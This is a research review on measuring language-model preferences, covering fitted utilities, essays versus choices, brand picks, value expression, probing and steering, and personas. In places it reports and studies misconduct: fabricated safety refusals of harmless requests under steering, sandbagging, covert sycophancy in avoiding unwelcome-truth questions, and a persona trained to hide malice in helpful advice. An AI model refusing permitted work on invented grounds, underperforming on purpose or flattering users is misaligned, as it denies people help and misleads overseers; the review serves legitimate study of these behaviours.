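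The harmful outcomes complicate the conclusion that preferences have no effect on effort. The experimenters chose these outcomes without using the fitted rankings, and models had probably been trained to oppose them. But a model would probably rank bioweapons research very low if it were among the ranked outcomes. The experiment therefore rules out a sizeable effect for ordinary likes and dislikes, and leaves open whether utilities predict worse work for outcomes that a model is close to refusing to support.

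### Whether the models had any effort to spare

Developers train assistants to give the best answer they can. If a model already writes as well as it can, the prospect of an outcome it prefers can't improve its work, and the contest wouldn't detect a real motive.

The effort instruction directly tests this objection. Adding it to a prompt that promised money for a children's hospital improved the writing in about three-quarters of the comparisons that had a winner, so the models were able to put in more effort than they did without it. But entries for high-utility outcomes were no better than the entries written without the instruction.

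The objection does hold for some other tests. Zhou and Ackerman also found no advantage for high-utility outcomes on benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. But a strong appeal for effort hadn't raised scores on several of these benchmarks either, so those benchmarks can't show whether a preferred outcome motivates a model. Slama and colleagues didn't include an effort instruction in their agentic tasks, so the lack of an effect there is harder to interpret.

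The objection still stands in a weaker form, because training may have taught models to change their effort when a user asks them to, but not when something else depends on the result. The effort instruction is a request, whereas the sponsor's promise is only information. Slama and colleagues similarly suggest that training for helpfulness may suppress the effect of preferences. If so, the effect could appear where that training is weaker or the situation is ambiguous. They also suggest an alternative, that the preferences are shallow associations learned from text, which can produce a consistent ranking without giving the model a reason to act. The contests can't distinguish between these two explanations.

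Another objection is that the models may have realised that no sponsor existed. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes, such as funding a bioweapon, were also fictional but still changed the writing, and that models rarely expressed suspicion when they reasoned before answering. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't produce an effect of utility either. The first point is not decisive, because a mention of bioweapons could make a model cautious even if it thought the contest was fictional.

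### Ratings of motivation

Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, and a critic of the contests cited their work as evidence that preferences do drive behaviour. They asked five older models, including GPT-4o, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of more than 1,300 tasks. The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two attempts.

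The ratings also predicted other behaviour. In separate conversations, models tended to choose the tasks they had rated higher. When a model chose the same task twice, it had rated that task an average of 12 points higher than the one it rejected. Ratings given before a task had a correlation of 0.33 with a judge's score for the finished work, and ratings given afterwards had a correlation of 0.41.

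But the tasks themselves differed, and they included counting from one to a billion, physical activities, and illegal or unethical requests. A language model can't finish the count, and its low rating may reflect this. The rating would then be a forecast of how well the task will go, as Ackerman pointed out in reply. It would predict the quality of the work even if motivation had no effect on effort. Of the judge's seven scores, the one for task completion correlated most strongly with the ratings, as this explanation would predict.

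In a part of the study that is a better comparison with the contests, Nahum and colleagues kept the task the same and added short statements to the prompts, such as a promise of $1,000 for success or a warning that the work was pointless. The promises raised the models' ratings of their motivation but had mixed effects on effort and quality. The threat of losing money, however, improved effort and performance in four of the five models. Discouraging statements reliably made the work worse, though one of them told the model that there was no point in trying hard, which is close to an instruction to try less.

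The two studies' results therefore agree more than their conclusions do. Direct statements about effort affect writing quality much more reliably than promised rewards do. Nahum and colleagues also didn't choose their rewards from the models' own rankings, so their study can't show whether the rewards a model prefers work better than others.

### What a fitted utility can be used for

Olli Järviniemi thought people would expect GPT-4o's exchange rates to lead it, among other things, to count a Japanese life ten times as heavily as an American one when comparing charities. The results on donation advice make some lean in that direction plausible, because advice is close to the original question. They don't support the factor of ten, because a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how large a difference in advice will be. Finding a troubling ranking is therefore a good reason to test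 the model's recommendations and refusals on the same subject.

Another of his examples was that the model would accept greater risks to American workers if it ran a company. A fitted utility is only a hypothesis about such behavior. The models that divided money evenly on questionnaires kept the money in games, and the models that made medical decisions often misdescribed their own priorities. A developer who wants to know how a model will weigh safety against profit should fit its preferences to decisions between the two, using the same kind of prompt and information that the model will have in deployment.

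The evidence that fitted utilities predict behavior is weakest for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test or task. Slama and colleagues state that they didn't measure sandbagging itself, and preferences show little sign of affecting effort on ordinary tasks. A low utility for some outcome is therefore weak evidence that a model will do poor work when that outcome is at stake. These results don't guarantee safety either. Zhou and Ackerman didn't test the most capable models available, and Slama and colleagues kept reasoning to a minimum, which a model would probably need in order to decide when to underperform strategically.

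## Whether what models write freely predicts what they choose

A model that often writes about a topic may also pick it when offered a choice. In Wang and colleagues' records of 20 models, free essays and choices broadly matched, but studies of brands and moral values found that the two often differ.

### Four hundred essays

Wang and colleagues asked each model 20 times to write about anything it wanted, in any format and style. Llama 3.3 70B, one of the 20 models, labelled the tone of 336 of the 400 essays (84%) as contemplative. The next most common labels were "whimsical" (19 essays) and "lyrical" (17). Memory was the main theme in 38 essays and attention in 28, and many others dealt with silence, stillness or imperfection. The models seldom wrote anything informative or instructive, although that is most of what they write for users.

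The 84% is an output frequency, not a departure, because it isn't compared with a reference distribution. What models write for users is a poor reference, since users mostly ask for information and instructions. A better one would be what people or base models write when given the same invitation. The log ratio would be 0.34 if 60% of people's essays were contemplative, and 2.1 if 10% were. Wang and colleagues list the lack of base models and of a human baseline as limitations.

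### From essays to questions

To connect the essays with choices, the researchers had Llama 3.3 70B turn essays into questions. Given an essay, the model wrote a question that someone might post on Quora, a question-and-answer site, and that could draw an answer similar to the essay. An essay on mycology, for example, became a casual question about what makes fungi so special. The instructions varied the questions' length, grammar and capitalisation, and ruled out anything that sounded like an essay assignment.

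Wang and colleagues call the results "leisure" questions. They added 20 of them to 180 real Quora questions in nine categories, such as troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. Each model then saw 900 pairs of questions from different categories, picked one from each pair and answered it.

Nearly every model preferred the leisure questions to every other category, often by hundreds of Elo points. Explaining concepts and troubleshooting came next, while all 20 models ranked product recommendations and ethical judgments low. The gap between a model's top and bottom categories was typically over 600 points, and a 600-point gap means the model picks the top one 97% of the time.

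The essays therefore predicted the choices, but only for the models as a group. The leisure questions came from the pooled essays of all the tested models, and every model saw the same 20, so the experiment can't show whether a model that writes about fungi chooses questions about fungi more often than a model that writes about silence.

### One preference or one learned style

The two measures may match because the models prefer abstract reflection, and so write it when left alone and choose it when offered. Alternatively, post-training may have taught the models a reflective style, and they may pick whichever question best fits the kind of text they already produce.

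A model can have a strong stylistic habit that doesn't reflect a preference. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) reports that every model tested used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, across many forms and subjects. GPT-OSS 20B used "quiet" in 66% of its poems. Gemma 3 used "plea" in 26% to 53% of poems, depending on model size, and no other model used it in more than 2%. Gemma's frequent use of the word is not a good reason to infer that it likes pleas. A contemplative tone in essays may be the same sort of habit.

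The two explanations make different predictions about how a question's author and topic affect choices, but the leisure experiment can't separate these effects. Of the 514 questions used in the comparisons, including those for a later analysis of question features, 494 came from Quora and the other 20 were the leisure questions, so every machine-written question was also a leisure question. The fungi question is also close to a request to explain a concept, the kind of human-written question the models most preferred.

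Four controls would help:

- Use the same procedure to turn repair guides and product reviews into questions. If models prefer these to human questions on the same subjects, they are responding to the machine's wording.
- Offer questions that people asked about memory, silence and attention. If models still favour them, the subject matters.
- Make a separate set of questions from each model's essays and test every model on every set. A model with its own preferences should like its own set more than other models do.
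- Ask people to write about anything they want, and turn their essays into questions. If models like these just as much, the original result has little to do with what models write.

Comparing the essays and choices of base models with those of the assistants built from them would show how much post-training added to the taste for leisure. Wang and colleagues call this taste "emergent" because developers reward models for helping users and writing code, not for musing about stillness. That is a reasonable guess, but raters may reward a thoughtful tone in answers to ordinary questions, and the tone could spread to the models' other writing.

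### Preferences that don't appear in the essays

The same models have other strong preferences that nobody could have predicted from their essays, such as an aversion to tedious work. Wang and colleagues offered the models two versions of the same task, one always twice as long as the other. The tedious tasks were converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals and sorting words alphabetically. The creative tasks were writing crossword clues, metaphors and joke expansions of acronyms. For most tasks, the choices ranged from 5 or 10 items to 80 or 160.

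A model that prefers short answers in general would choose the shorter version of both kinds of task, so the researchers fitted a curve to each model's choices on each task, showing how often it chose the shorter version at each output length. They averaged each curve over the range of lengths and subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. At the same length, models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, and this gap was larger in more capable models.

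The tasks also differ in how easy they are to get wrong. The tedious ones have right answers, which writing a metaphor does not, and the prompt told models not to show their working. Converting 160 temperatures gives a model 160 chances to make a mistake. A model that avoids errors would produce the same pattern as one that avoids tedium. Testing a tedious task that is hard to get wrong, such as copying out a list, would help distinguish the two motives.

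Wang and colleagues also used tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of work from 44 occupations. Models favoured professional, scientific and technical services over real estate, retail and finance. Essays about memory and attention don't predict that order. Models also seldom wrote informative essays but ranked explaining concepts near the top, so a topic's absence from the essays doesn't show that models dislike it.

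Some preferences depend on having someone to answer, and a model writing an essay on a topic of its choice has no one's question to answer. Wang and colleagues labelled their questions for 15 features and estimated the effect of each with the others held constant. Models strongly avoided obscene questions (−463 Elo points) and questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome (−310). A 310-point gap means a model picks the question with the unwelcome answer only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids disappointing the user by not taking the question.

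These labels are partly subjective. Each model labelled the questions itself, and agreement between models was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The aversion to unwelcome truths was stronger when measured with each model's own labels than with the majority's. This may be because each model avoids what it judges unwelcome, or because whatever makes a model avoid a question also affects how it labels that question.

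### Different prompts, different subjects

What models produce freely also depends on what the prompt lets them do. In another 20 sessions per model, Wang and colleagues provided a command line, web search and a tool for ending the session, and told the model it had some free time. Models that had written similar essays now did different things. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and simulate the Game of Life, a grid of cells that changes according to simple rules. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news. Weaker models such as Llama 3.1 8B often got confused by the tools and ended the session early.

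The models appear to have the same interests in their essays but different ones in their tool sessions. Part of this difference may come from the wording, because the essay prompt didn't mention free time. Skill also matters, because a model interested in fractals can't show that interest in a tool session if it can't operate the tools.

Even without tools, the prompt makes a large difference to what models write. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) gave models minimal prompts with no topic. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most frequent subject was literature, at 9.1%, DeepSeek often wrote religious text, and Qwen often wrote multiple-choice questions. Many outputs degenerated into repeated phrases, and some of Llama's contained links to personal Facebook and Instagram accounts. These outputs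 look more like fragments of training text than like interests.

Wang and colleagues also included a GPT-OSS model among the 20 they tested. A researcher might conclude that this family of models likes code if the prompt is nearly empty, or that it likes quiet reflection if the prompt invites an essay. The essays better predicted how most of the 20 models chose between questions, since those models chose leisure questions over troubleshooting ones. That may be because an invitation to write an essay is more like a user's question than a nearly empty prompt is.

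*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) describes a more direct way to connect the two measurements. The experimenters sent each model three open prompts, 100 times each, and used the most common themes in the replies as the topics for a later experiment, so that it tested topics the models bring up themselves. But two of the three prompts asked what the model would *most like* to talk about, so the replies are closer to stated preferences than to free output.

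### Naming a brand and picking one

A model can mention one thing most often and choose another. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) first measured what models name when they have no options, giving 105 models 96 prompts that each asked for one word, such as "Name a tree". Oak made up 95% of the answers to that prompt, compared with 31% of American students' first answers in a survey. The models' top answer was also the most frequent one in ordinary writing in only 14 of the 96 categories, so they weren't just repeating the most common word in their training text.

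*How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) extends the same method from naming to choosing. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 brand categories, from soda to cloud providers. In separate conversations, each model had to name a brand, choose one and recommend one. In a fourth version, the model made a recommendation and then answered "Which one would you pick?"

| What the model had to do | Answers that match the brand the same model usually names | Categories, out of 42, where the models' top brand differs from the one they name |
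|---|---|---|
| Name a brand | 89% | 0 |
| Choose a brand | 73% | 6 |
| Recommend a brand | 57% | 16 |
| Make a recommendation, then pick one brand | 31% | 26 |

For running shoes, models name Nike but pick Brooks. They also name Chrome but pick Firefox, and name Google but pick DuckDuckGo. The brands they name are market leaders, and most of the brands they pick are smaller ones with a specialist following. The size of the gap depends on the question, as the widely different counts in the table show. Just replacing "name" with "choose" changed the top brand in only six categories.

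The models still mentioned the market leaders when they recommended brands. In the two-step version, the brand a model usually names appeared in 83% of its recommendations. When that brand appeared, the model listed it first 60% of the time but picked it only 37% of the time, compared with 30% for a random pick from the list. So neither how often nor how early a model mentioned a brand predicted its pick well.

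Mentions and picks differ because they depend on different associations in the training text. People mention Nike when they write about sponsorship, fashion and sport, but someone advising a friend about running shoes may be more likely to recommend Brooks. A model that predicts text well has to learn both patterns. The base version of Tulu 3, an open model, continued "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20 samples, and "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20. A count of every browser mention would combine the two patterns and mostly reflect how often each kind of sentence occurs.

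An order effect in lists supports the same conclusion. Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash list 200 fictional cities, then asked several models to choose between pairs of them. The list moved through themes, such as seasons, medieval trades and mythology. If models listed their favourites first, cities from earlier themes would have won more often than not. With the Gemini models, they won less than 44% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured ancient cities and mythical places, which it had listed only after more than 140 other names.

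Choices also depend on how the question is worded. When Blumer and colleagues asked which city the model would "put first", it overwhelmingly picked the one that came first alphabetically. A researcher who finds that free output does not predict a choice should therefore check that the choice stays the same when the question is reworded in a few ways.

### How training changes the pick

Parikh traced the brands through three series of open models whose developers released a version after each stage of training. Parikh gave each version a list of three brands, including the one the 102 models usually name and the one they usually pick, then measured the probability of each brand after the words "I'd pick", with the list in both orders. The table shows how often the picked brand would be chosen over the named one, averaged over the 26 categories.

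| Model series | Base model | After training on example answers | Change from preference training, in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 58% | 52% | +24 (16 to 33) |
| Tulu 3 8B | 54% | 58% | +11 (6 to 16) |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 63% | 57% | +16 (7 to 25) |

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains models on example answers, taught them to reply but hardly changed this choice. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, changed it in all three series. A final stage of reinforcement learning changed it little further.

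The preference data contained almost no brands. Parikh searched 260,000 pairs of answers used to train OLMo 3 for recommendations in these categories. Preferred answers named the picked brand three times and rejected answers named it once, so the models must have generalised from comparisons about other things. The same change appeared in choices that didn't involve brands. When OLMo 3 7B had to choose a sauce, the probability of pesto rose from 5% in the base model to 27% after training on examples and 67% after preference training.

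Sharpening, which makes common outputs more common, doesn't explain this change. Preference training tended to raise brands that the base model was less likely to name. The correlations were weak, between −0.14 and −0.23, but sharpening would have made them positive.

Parikh suspects that the taste comes from the language models that judged which answers were better. GPT-4o rated the answers used to train Tulu, and preference training moved Tulu's picks 8 points (interval 2 to 14) towards the brands GPT-4o recommends. Parikh had to get those recommendations from a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers. A similar test on the two OLMo series found no effect, though their training data came from several models and had no single judge.

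The stage at which the pick changes is also less certain for OLMo 3 7B. Parikh sampled the model's actual answers when it chose from lists it had written earlier in training. With preference training, the picked brand's share of these answers rose only from 34% to 36%, while its probability rose from 37% to 51%. The share then rose to 42% with reinforcement learning. In the other two series, samples and probabilities agreed much better.

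These results help explain how a model's change from an earlier version could predict its choice when raw frequency doesn't. If a model goes from a 52% to a 76% chance of picking Brooks over Nike, Brooks's log ratio is about 1.1 nats higher than Nike's, even if Nike remains the brand the model names. But this log ratio comes from the same question as the pick, so it isn't an independent prediction. An independent test would measure both brands in free output, such as short stories about runners, before and after preference training, and then check whether the model picks the brand that gained.

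### Values in long answers

For moral values, researchers have compared what models decide with what they write at length. Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, tested the base and post-trained versions of five small open models on 1,360 everyday dilemmas, such as whether a woman should disclose her health status. The dataset links each possible action to several values, such as honesty or privacy, which the model doesn't see. To score the values, Nair and Wang used TrueSkill, an algorithm for rating players in team games. Each decision counts as a win for the team of values linked to the chosen action, and over many dilemmas the algorithm estimates how much each value contributed.

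In the long version, each model wrote 5, 10 or 20 arguments about a dilemma. GPT-4o identified the values in each argument, and a value scored higher the earlier it first appeared. For example, if honesty first appeared in the second of ten arguments in one answer and the fourth of ten in another, its average position would be 0.3 and its score −0.3.

The scores from decisions and long answers were weakly correlated, and post-training modestly improved the match. Rankings from long answers also varied with the number of arguments. The rankings from 10 and 20 arguments matched each other better than either matched the ranking from five.

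The weak correlation has several possible causes. Nair and Wang told the models to put arguments for their preferred values first, so the long answers contain a stated ranking and are not purely free output. A model may also be bad at sorting its arguments. Rankings also varied somewhat between repeated samples, especially for OLMo. If repeated long answers correlated with each other at only 0.5, even perfectly reliable decisions based on the same values should correlate with them at no more than about 0.7.

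Values that a model favoured in its decisions appeared in more varied arguments. Arguments for less favoured values were more specific, partly because the models added counterarguments in support of values they ranked higher. A researcher who ranked a model's values by how specific its arguments were would therefore often get the order backwards.

Researchers disagree about whether models answer open and multiple-choice questions differently. According to the review in *GYROval*, some find stronger cultural leanings when they remove the fixed options, and others find fairly consistent answers. In one small check, five of six free answers by GPT-4 favoured neither side. A forced choice would have made the model pick a side each time, so the two formats could give different results without either being wrong.

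The values a model expresses can depend on the situation as well as the format. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compares models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts between values. It subtracts the average score in each setting to isolate the relative priority of each value. Models gave higher priority to established practices, personal agency and the welfare of people close at hand in the conflicts than in the questionnaire. This is another reason not to expect a model's general essay on fairness to predict its decision about a particular colleague.

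The post *brief explorations in llm value rankings* found that the values models express in written answers sometimes predict their behaviour on a separate set of questions unrelated to safety, but not consistently. The written answers respond to 43,960 chat questions, each of which gives a model the chance to express two different values. An automated grader had scored how strongly each answer expressed them, and the post uses these scores to rank each model's values.

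### Values in real conversations

Models' replies to users are also free output. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for help with something subjective, split equally between three models and 20 languages. Claude labelled which of 339 values were present in each conversation. These values were condensed from the 3,307 that *Values in the Wild* (2025) had identified in earlier conversations.

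The researchers then combined values that tend to appear together into four axes, such as warmth against rigour and deference against caution. Because users ask different models for different things, the researchers controlled for each conversation's task and topic and for the values the user expressed. The four axes capture about 15% of the remaining variation, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

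Claude Opus 4.7 leaned towards caution by 0.24 standard deviations and Sonnet 4.6 towards deference by 0.14, a gap of 0.38. If the scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of one, a random Opus 4.7 conversation is more cautious than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation about 61% of the time. The difference would be hard to notice in a single conversation, but it could affect the advice that millions of users receive.

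Such figures show how the models differ from one another, but not whether any is cautious, because zero on each axis is the average over these same Claude conversations. If the next versions of all three models became much more cautious by the same amount, and Anthropic recalculated the average, each model's position would stay the same. To measure how cautious Claude is in general, Anthropic would need a reference distribution, such as replies to the same messages from human advisers, base models or other companies' assistants.

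Comparisons between languages are harder to interpret. Claude expressed the most warmth in Hindi and Arabic and the most rigour in English and Russian. People who write in Hindi may expect warmer replies from anyone, in which case Claude is following a convention. Comparing its replies with human replies in each language would help check this. Claude also did the labelling, so part of the difference could come from it recognising warmth differently in Hindi than in Russian.

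The conversations also don't include alternative replies the models could have chosen. Almost any assistant responds warmly to a user who asks for encouragement, and the controls can remove this effect only to the extent that the labels capture it. Anthropic could test the axes by showing each model pairs of draft replies to the same message, one warmer and one more rigorous, and asking which it would send. If the axes reflect what the models tend to choose, Sonnet 4.6 should pick the warmer reply more often than Opus 4.7, even when neither model wrote the drafts.

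## Effects of training stage and persona, and evidence from inside the network

When a model's writing and its choices disagree, collecting more samples of either may not explain why. Researchers can also examine the network's internal activity as it processes an option, or compare versions of the model from different stages of training. Both kinds of evidence suggest that a fitted utility describes the network only in a particular role.

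### Probes and steering

As a network processes a token, its layers repeatedly update a long list of numbers, the network's activations. A linear probe predicts something from these numbers by multiplying each one by a weight and adding up the results. With x for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant, a probe for utility is

μ̂ = w·x + b

Suppose there are only two activations, 2 and 1, with weights 0.5 and −1 and a constant of 0.2. The predicted utility is (0.5 × 2) + (−1 × 1) + 0.2 = 0.2. Researchers choose the weights that best predict the utilities of some options, then test the probe on other options.

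Activation steering changes the activations while the model is running, usually by adding a multiple of a vector such as w. In the example, adding w once changes the activations to 2.5 and 0 and raises the predicted utility to 1.45. This increase follows from the arithmetic alone, so the test is whether the model's choices also change.

Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the activations the outcome produced. The probes predicted held-out choices better in larger models, where they were nearly as accurate as utilities fitted directly to the choices. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models represent utilities internally.

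The probes might instead be detecting facts about the outcomes. If a network represents an asteroid impact as a disaster and a kayak as a gift, a probe has enough information to rank them, and larger networks represent more such facts. A probe could presumably learn to rank cities by population in the same way. To show that activations represent a preference, researchers need to change the preference while keeping the option the same.

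### A preference vector

Gilg and colleagues ran this kind of test on two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They drew 6,000 tasks from user requests, mathematics problems, harmful requests and other collections, and fitted utilities to each model's enacted choices between pairs of tasks. They then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each task's text, when the model had read only that task.

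Gilg and colleagues report that the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities of new tasks at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they trained the probe on 13 of the 14 topics and tested it on the remaining one, the correlations were 0.83 and 0.87. The probe must therefore use more than a list of liked and disliked topics. A probe was less accurate, especially on new topics, when trained on the output of a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about but makes no choices.

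The same probe also scored true statements higher than false ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a random true statement would outscore a random false one about 91% of the time in Gemma and 82% in Qwen. The probe's weights, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector, may therefore represent something broader than liking a task, such as whether the assistant would endorse a piece of text.

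Prompts that changed the models' preferences also changed the probe's scores. For example, the experimenters told a model "you adore cheese" or "you hate cheese" and offered it tasks about cheese. On tasks about the subject named in the prompt, the change in score correlated at about 0.95 with the change in how often the model chose the task.

This result alone might only mean that the network had detected a favourable sentence about cheese. A harder test used tasks such as a mathematics problem about cheese, with a prompt stating that the model loved cheese but found mathematics tedious. The prompt did not specify which feeling should take priority, yet the correlation was still 0.88. In another test, the experimenters changed one sentence in a ten-sentence biography from a liking to a dislike. The task that matched the changed sentence had the largest difference in score among 50 tasks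 in 36 of 40 comparisons for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

### Steering choices

To test whether the vector affects choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from its activations for the other. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. With the signs reversed, it chose that same task about 1% of the time. A random vector of the same size had no effect.

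The vector also affected behaviour outside paired choices. Adding it throughout the prompt raised Gemma's compliance with a set of harmful requests from 0% to 65%. Subtracting it made Gemma refuse harmless requests and invent safety concerns to justify the refusals. But the vector doesn't simply control obedience, because adding too much sometimes made Gemma turn down work as beneath it.

The size of the effect depends on where in the network researchers intervene. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, used a probe from a later layer and moved Gemma's choices by only about 17 percentage points, even on pairs where the model was undecided. The later experiments searched for the most effective layer, and the researchers chose which range of strengths to report after seeing the results. In Qwen, none of their methods produced a comparable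 effect. The probe detects preference information in both models, but the evidence that this vector controls choices comes from Gemma.

### The evil persona

In the most informative test, Gemma was prompted to play Damien Kross, a persona who enjoys cruelty and is disgusted by constructive tasks. Kross's utilities have a slight negative correlation with the Assistant's, so a probe that had learned only the Assistant's preferences should also correlate negatively with them. Instead, when the Assistant's probe was applied to the activations Gemma produced as Kross, it had a correlation of 0.243 with Kross's utilities.

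That prediction is weak, accounting for about 6% of the variance, but it is in the right direction. The earlier report tested a persona with the same name, using activations from a slightly different place, and found a correlation of −0.16, so the result for this persona is fragile. The pattern across personas is more consistent. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a contrarian, and tested each probe on the other six. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

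The probe's ranking of harmful and harmless versions of the same task also reversed. When Gemma replied as the Assistant, the probe scored harmful tasks 4.52 lower than harmless ones on average. When Gemma replied as Kross, the probe scored them 1.15 higher. The text-encoder probe still scored harmful tasks lower, so the wording of the conversation alone may not explain the reversal. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of a reply that carried out the task. The evil prompt narrowed the gap without reversing it at the end of the user's request in Gemma and at both positions in Qwen.

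Steering with the Assistant's vector also worked on the other personas. Across six of them, switching from subtracting the vector to adding it raised the average chance of choosing a task from about 5% to 95%. Steering could even make Kross pick harmless tasks, so the vector doesn't just make the model follow its persona prompt more closely. In open-ended replies, adding the vector appeared to make Kross more evil and the contrarian more contrarian, but it didn't make the Assistant measurably more evil. The vector seems to represent roughly "good, according to the current character".

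### Whose preference it is

A fitted utility might belong to the network, to the persona or only to the prompt. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) discuss the related question of what the mind would be if a language model had one. One candidate is the model itself, meaning the weights that all conversations share. Another is a virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They add two candidates based on personas, which they define as stable profiles of beliefs, values and traits that researchers can recognise in new contexts.

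A fitted utility is hard to attribute to the weights, because the same weights produce both the Assistant's ranking and the Kross persona's. The usual measurements, which use no persona prompt, describe the Assistant. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt gave Gemma almost the same utilities (r = 0.975), so omitting it isn't an unusual condition.

Kross's prompt lists the kinds of task he likes, so his ranking partly reflects what the experimenters wrote. Personas trained into the weights avoid this problem. Gilg and colleagues tested eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have particular characters, including one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. That version's utilities correlated at −0.14 with the ordinary assistant's, although no prompt told it what to like. A probe trained on the ordinary assistant predicted the malicious version's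 utilities with a correlation of 0.25, though this figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers used the best layer for each character.

### Unconditional preferences

According to the account of goal agnosticism, an ideal predictor has no unconditional preferences about the outside world, meaning preferences that hold whatever the prompt. Gemma's fitted utilities change with its persona, so it is hard to claim from them that Gemma has an unconditional preference. The Assistant's least preferred tasks are harmful requests, but one paragraph of instructions can reverse even this aversion.

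The reversal doesn't prove that no preference survives, since an actor who chooses cruelty while playing a villain can still dislike it. Seven personas are also a small sample, and most pairs of them had weakly positive correlations, perhaps because the prompts left many tastes unspecified or because the network itself influences choices under every persona. Gilg and colleagues have utilities for thousands of tasks under all seven personas, so they could look for tasks that every persona ranks near the top or bottom. If those tasks kept their places under many new prompts and in character-trained models, they would be better candidates for unconditional preferences than tasks picked from the Assistant's ranking alone.

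### Shared machinery

Marks and colleagues think that preferences belong to the characters a network simulates. Similarly, a novelist must keep track of what each character wants, and could use the same skills for a saint and a murderer. Marks and colleagues cite evidence that networks represent the Assistant with many of the same internal features that represent people and fictional characters in the training text.

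The opposing view is that if one vector controls the choices of every persona, the network may have an evaluative system of its own beneath the personas. Transfer between personas doesn't settle this, because a novelist's skills would also transfer between characters. For the view to hold, the personas would have to share *content* as well as machinery, meaning some taste that appears whichever persona is active.

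Gilg and colleagues looked for such a taste and didn't find one. When a probe trained on one persona mispredicted another's preferences, its errors leaned towards the preferences of the persona it was trained on. After they allowed for this, the predictions resembled the Assistant's preferences about as much as they resembled those of several other personas. This counts against the idea that the Assistant underlies every role. It is weaker evidence against a hidden agent with different tastes, since such an agent's preferences need not resemble those of any of the seven personas.

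Beckmann and Butlin suggest that personas share most of their circuitry, and that a few directions in the activations adjust how it works. An experiment by Gilg and colleagues fits this poorly. They trained Qwen to be a sadist and found almost no transfer between its probe and the ordinary assistant's (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05). Training a character into the weights may create partly separate mechanisms for preferences, but in Llama, the probe trained on the ordinary assistant partly predicted the preferences of the character-trained versions. Qwen is also much larger than Llama and has a different design, and Gilg and colleagues note that larger models may have room to keep personas more separate.

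Part of what produces the assistant's preferences seems to exist before post-training. The earlier report trained a probe on the activations of the base version of Gemma to predict the finished assistant's choices. On new topics, the probe's predictions correlated with the assistant's utilities at 0.63, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the assistant's own activations and 0.35 for one on a text-encoding model. The base-model probe fell furthest behind the assistant probe on safety-related requests, mathematics and coding, which developers emphasise in post-training.

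The report offers two explanations. The base model may represent what the current character values, and the assistant may reuse this ability. Or the base model may represent only descriptive features that happen to predict the assistant's choices, which post-training turns into evaluations. The assistant's probe followed changes of character, and testing whether the base model's probe does too would help distinguish the two explanations.

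### Opinions learned in post-training

Two studies from October 2026 changed the training to find out where preferences come from. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) controlled the opinions in the post-training data of three base models. They used survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. For each pair of groups, they made 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group ranged from 0% to 100%.

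The agreement score is the number of questions on which the trained model gives the first group's answer, divided by the number on which it gives either group's answer. A score of 0.5 means the model gives each group's answer equally often. If Democrats are the first group and 70% of the training answers are Democratic, a score of 0.85 means training has amplified the imbalance.

They tested each model on two sets of questions:

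- On questions that the training data had covered in other words, every training method amplified the imbalance. Picking only the likeliest answer could by itself turn a small lean into a large one, but the amplification remained when Liu and colleagues used the full probabilities.
- On questions that the training data hadn't covered, the models moved in the same direction, but less. Most of the change came as the first group's share rose from 30% to 70%, and more extreme mixtures added little.

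When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed close to the proportions in the data. Reasoning reduced the amplification but did not reduce the preference itself.

The order of training also had effects that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Liu and colleagues compared versions of Llama that had ended up roughly neutral between the parties and made similar choices. They told each model to disregard its earlier instructions and give the answer of the party it leaned away from. Models that had been neutral after the first of two training stages changed 58% of the answers that had agreed with the party they leaned toward. Models that had first learned a Republican or Democratic lean, and then lost it, changed only 7% and 5%, respectively.

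Preferences can also come from data that contains no opinions. Liu and colleagues used models with different political, educational or religious leanings to answer ordinary test questions, including mathematics problems, and trained smaller models on the answers. The smaller models leaned towards the same groups as the models that produced the answers. Counting the opinions in the new training data would not reveal the source of those leanings.

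### Moving beliefs between checkpoints

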